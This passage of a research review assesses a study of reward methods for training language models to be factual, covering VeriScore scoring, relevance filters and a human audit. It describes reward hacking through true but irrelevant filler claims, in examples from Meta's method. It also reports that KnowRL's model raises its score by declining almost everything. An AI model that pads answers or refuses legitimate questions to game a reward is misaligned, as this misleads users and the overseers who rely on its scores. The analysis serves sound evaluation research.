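Because VeriScore doesn't measure relevance, Amatya and colleagues also computed F1@K after using a language model to remove claims that didn't address the prompt. K was 20 for biographies and 19 for Alpaca-Fact.

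| Method | Biography precision | Biography F1, filtered | Alpaca-Fact precision | Alpaca-Fact F1, filtered | TruthfulQA accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained model | 35.1% | 0.325 | 61.8% | 0.500 | 41.6% |
| FLAME | 33.8% | 0.324 | 62.1% | 0.492 | 42.4% |
| FactAlign | 34.3% | 0.326 | 59.8% | 0.478 | 43.5% |
| KnowRL | 28.1% | 0.291 | 58.2% | 0.500 | 40.3% |
| Meta's method | 34.2% | 0.342 | 62.4% | 0.489 | 23.1% |
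| FAITH | 37.4% | 0.036 | 10.1% | 0.012 | 17.0% |

No method clearly beat the untrained model. Only two improvements were statistically significant, both on biographies and both after filtering.

FAITH's precision is an artefact of its short answers. The model was trained on question sets whose answers are a name or a date, and its biographies average three words and 0.4 supported claims. The untrained model's biographies average 274 words. On Alpaca-Fact, most of FAITH's answers contained no checkable claim and scored zero. Excluding them would raise its precision from 10.1% to 78.1%.

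The other is the 0.017 gain in F1 for Meta's method. It stops being significant if K is raised from 20 to 23, the value VeriScore's rule gives when the final version of Meta's model is included in the comparison. The reward probably didn't produce the gain, since F1 before filtering rose from 0.370 for the untrained model to 0.394 after the imitation stage, then fell to 0.383 after reinforcement learning.

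The imitation stage also accounts for the method's large drop in TruthfulQA accuracy, which had already fallen to 23.6% before reward training began. The same holds across the study, where reinforcement learning or preference training changed short-answer accuracy by at most 0.7 points and long-form precision and F1 by less than three points. None of these changes was significant.

Amatya and colleagues also scored every model's answers with every method's reward. FLAME's reward scored the untrained model's answers higher than those of the model trained with FLAME. Meta's reward scored the answers of the model trained on it highest, but only because all the other models' answers lacked the required format and got −1.

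### Filler claims

A filler claim is true but doesn't address the prompt. When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, the model trained with Meta's method wrote that it might not have any information about him, then explained that garden designers consider climate and soil, and named a few famous ones. The precision term for this answer was 0.93. When asked about Rangi Te Kanawa, the model gave facts about the opera singer Kiri Te Kanawa instead, and the precision term was 0.67.

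The formula makes this profitable. If a draft has F supported claims out of T, adding k true filler claims changes the precision term from F/(T + 1) to

(F + k)/(T + k + 1),

which is always higher. A draft with 10 supported claims out of 25 scores 0.38, and five filler claims raise that to 0.48. The increase is almost exactly the 0.1 that the draft could earn by beating the reference answer on relevance. For a draft with 30 supported claims out of 40, the same five fillers add only 0.03. Filler therefore pays best on subjects the model knows least about.

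Amatya and colleagues plotted reward against the number of filler claims in each biography and found that it rose. The Suarez and Te Kanawa answers came from a first run that omitted the relevance term by mistake, but the pattern was the same in a rerun that included it. In the rerun, the term contributed about 0.03 to an average reward of about 0.3.

They describe this as reward hacking, which goes further than their evidence. Filler appeared in 36% of the biographies by Meta's model, the lowest share among the methods that answer at length. The filter removed an average of 1.1 supported claims from each of its biographies and 1.4 from each of the untrained model's. On Alpaca-Fact, it removed more from Meta's model (4.4) than from the untrained one (4.0). So the reward does give credit for filler, but this short training run doesn't show that the model learned to write more of it. Chen and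 colleagues provide better evidence of that, because general statements increased in their own longer runs when they left out the relevance term.

VeriScore also gave credit for things that a reader would not count as facts. In a biography of the singer Mindy Smith, it extracted bare song titles as claims and marked them as supported. In another biography, it twice counted the statement that the subject was a community leader, because one copy had a grammatical error. Jiang and colleagues had warned about repeated claims two years earlier.

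### How far the scores move

Changing the scoring method affected the results more than any training method did, apart from FAITH's collapse into very short answers. These figures are all for the same answers from the untrained model.

| Change in scoring | Measure | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Remove irrelevant claims | Biography precision | 35.1% | 28.3% |
| Check against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of the web | Biography precision | 35.1% | 14.0% |
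| Raise K from 5 to 29 | Biography F1@K | 0.442 | 0.331 |
| Replace GPT-4o with gpt-oss-120b as judge | TruthfulQA accuracy | 41.6% | 46.6% |

Some of these shifts affected comparisons between models because they did not change every model's score equally. On Alpaca-Fact, Meta's method had the highest precision before filtering and tied for the lowest among the long-answer methods afterwards. Its biographies went from scoring slightly below the untrained model's to scoring significantly above them when the checker used Wikipedia as evidence. A researcher could therefore truthfully report either that the method helps or that it doesn't, depending on which evidence the checker uses.

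The Wikipedia articles supported only about two-fifths of the claims that web search supported, and the rest counted as unsupported. A person's early jobs or minor prizes may be listed on a university page but not on Wikipedia, so an agent trained against Wikipedia will learn to leave them out.

VeriScore is also noisy. When Amatya and colleagues ran it twice on the same answers, it extracted identical lists of claims from fewer than half of them. This noise matters more for a training reward than for a benchmark average.

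### The human audit of VeriScore

Two of the researchers then checked 300 claims by hand, 50 from each of the six models. They worked separately, without seeing the automatic verdicts, and judged each claim only by the search results and Wikipedia passages shown with it. Both concluded that 24 of the 300 were not claims.

They agreed with each other on 78% of the verdicts about web evidence, so the task is hard for people too. On the claims where they agreed, VeriScore matched them 84% of the time, and its errors were lopsided:

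| Automatic label | Share that both annotators confirmed |
| --- | --- |
| VeriScore: supported | 97% |
| VeriScore: unsupported | 65% |
| Relevance filter: relevant | 99% |
| Relevance filter: irrelevant | 55% |

The evidence supported about a third of the claims that VeriScore rejected. For example, suppose VeriScore accepts 12 of the 28 claims in a biography, which is roughly the average for the untrained model. If the audit's rates apply, the evidence supports about 17 of the 28, so the actual precision is about 62% rather than 43%.

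The high figure is useful for a reward because it means an agent can't easily earn credit for claims the evidence doesn't support, at least for the kinds of claims in this sample. Wrong rejections also do less damage than wrong acceptances. In one coding experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, two noisy checkers gave equally weak signals, as measured by J, but the model scored 16.0 when most of the checker's errors were wrong rejections and 14.6 when most were wrong acceptances.

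But deleting any rejected claim from the 28-claim biography raises Meta's precision term by about 0.015, whether or not the claim is true, so roughly one deletion in three would remove something the evidence supports. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit of 226,000 mathematics answers that a rule-based checker had rejected, of which 38.5% were correct. Repairing such errors raised the trained model's score from 51.8 to 54.5. Wrong rejections could do more harm to a report, because a drafting agent can also respond by leaving claims out.

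The relevance filter needs the same caution, because both annotators judged nearly half the claims it removed to be relevant. The drops in precision after filtering are therefore upper limits. Amatya and colleagues suggest rewarding only claims that are both supported and relevant. If this filter judged relevance, the reward would no longer encourage filler, but it would also discourage a good deal of useful context.

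The audit is small, with two annotators and 300 claims, and both annotators helped write the paper. It still involved more human checking than most of the studies behind these rewards.

### What the study's limits leave standing

The shared comparison used one model with 8 billion parameters, small adapters and one training run per method. Of these limitations, the small adapters are probably the least serious. *LoRA Without Regret*, a study by the AI company Thinking Machines, found that even very small adapters can match full training in reinforcement learning.

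The learning rate is a more serious problem. According to Thinking Machines' *LoRA Primer*, adapters typically need about ten times the learning rate of full training, and people often forget to raise it. Amatya and colleagues kept the rate that Chen and colleagues had used for full training. With a tenth of the steps and perhaps a tenth of the suitable rate, the flat reward isn't surprising. This objection doesn't apply to KnowRL or FAITH, whose original papers also used adapters.

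The test of FLAME has a different flaw. FLAME's first stage depends on training the model on its own answers, because Lin and colleagues found that training on unfamiliar text encourages errors. For the shared comparison, Amatya and colleagues reused answers written by the much larger Llama 2 70B, so the 8-billion-parameter model was learning from another model's knowledge. A fair test would have used new answers generated by the 8-billion-parameter model itself.

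FAITH's biographies are poor partly because they fall outside the task its paper defines, which is giving short answers to factual questions. Amatya and colleagues reply that the paper presents FAITH as a general method for factuality, but a developer who reads the definition would not use FAITH to train an agent that writes reports.

In *Only Say What You Know*, however, another team trained the same Llama model with Meta's reward, and its F1 on biographies rose from 48.2 to 55.0. Qwen3-8B's score barely changed, from 39.9 to 40.0. The Llama model's preliminary training may explain part of the difference.

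Meta's published result therefore remains neither confirmed nor refuted. The same is true of the study's conclusion that it matters little whether training is online or uses fixed pairs, because neither kind changed the models enough to compare the two.

The findings that don't depend on the training budget are better supported. KnowRL's released model gets its higher score by declining almost everything, which anyone can check without training a model. The reward for filler follows from Meta's formula. The evidence source, K, the judge and the relevance filter all changed the scores of answers that were already written, including the untrained model's. A developer testing whether such a reward works should therefore fix these settings before training, and report claim counts and refusals along with precision.

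Meta's method still needs a full-length run by another team, with the relevance term switched on and people checking a sample of the answers. Chen and colleagues have released their training code, their data and their faster version of VeriScore, so the main obstacle is the cost of computing.
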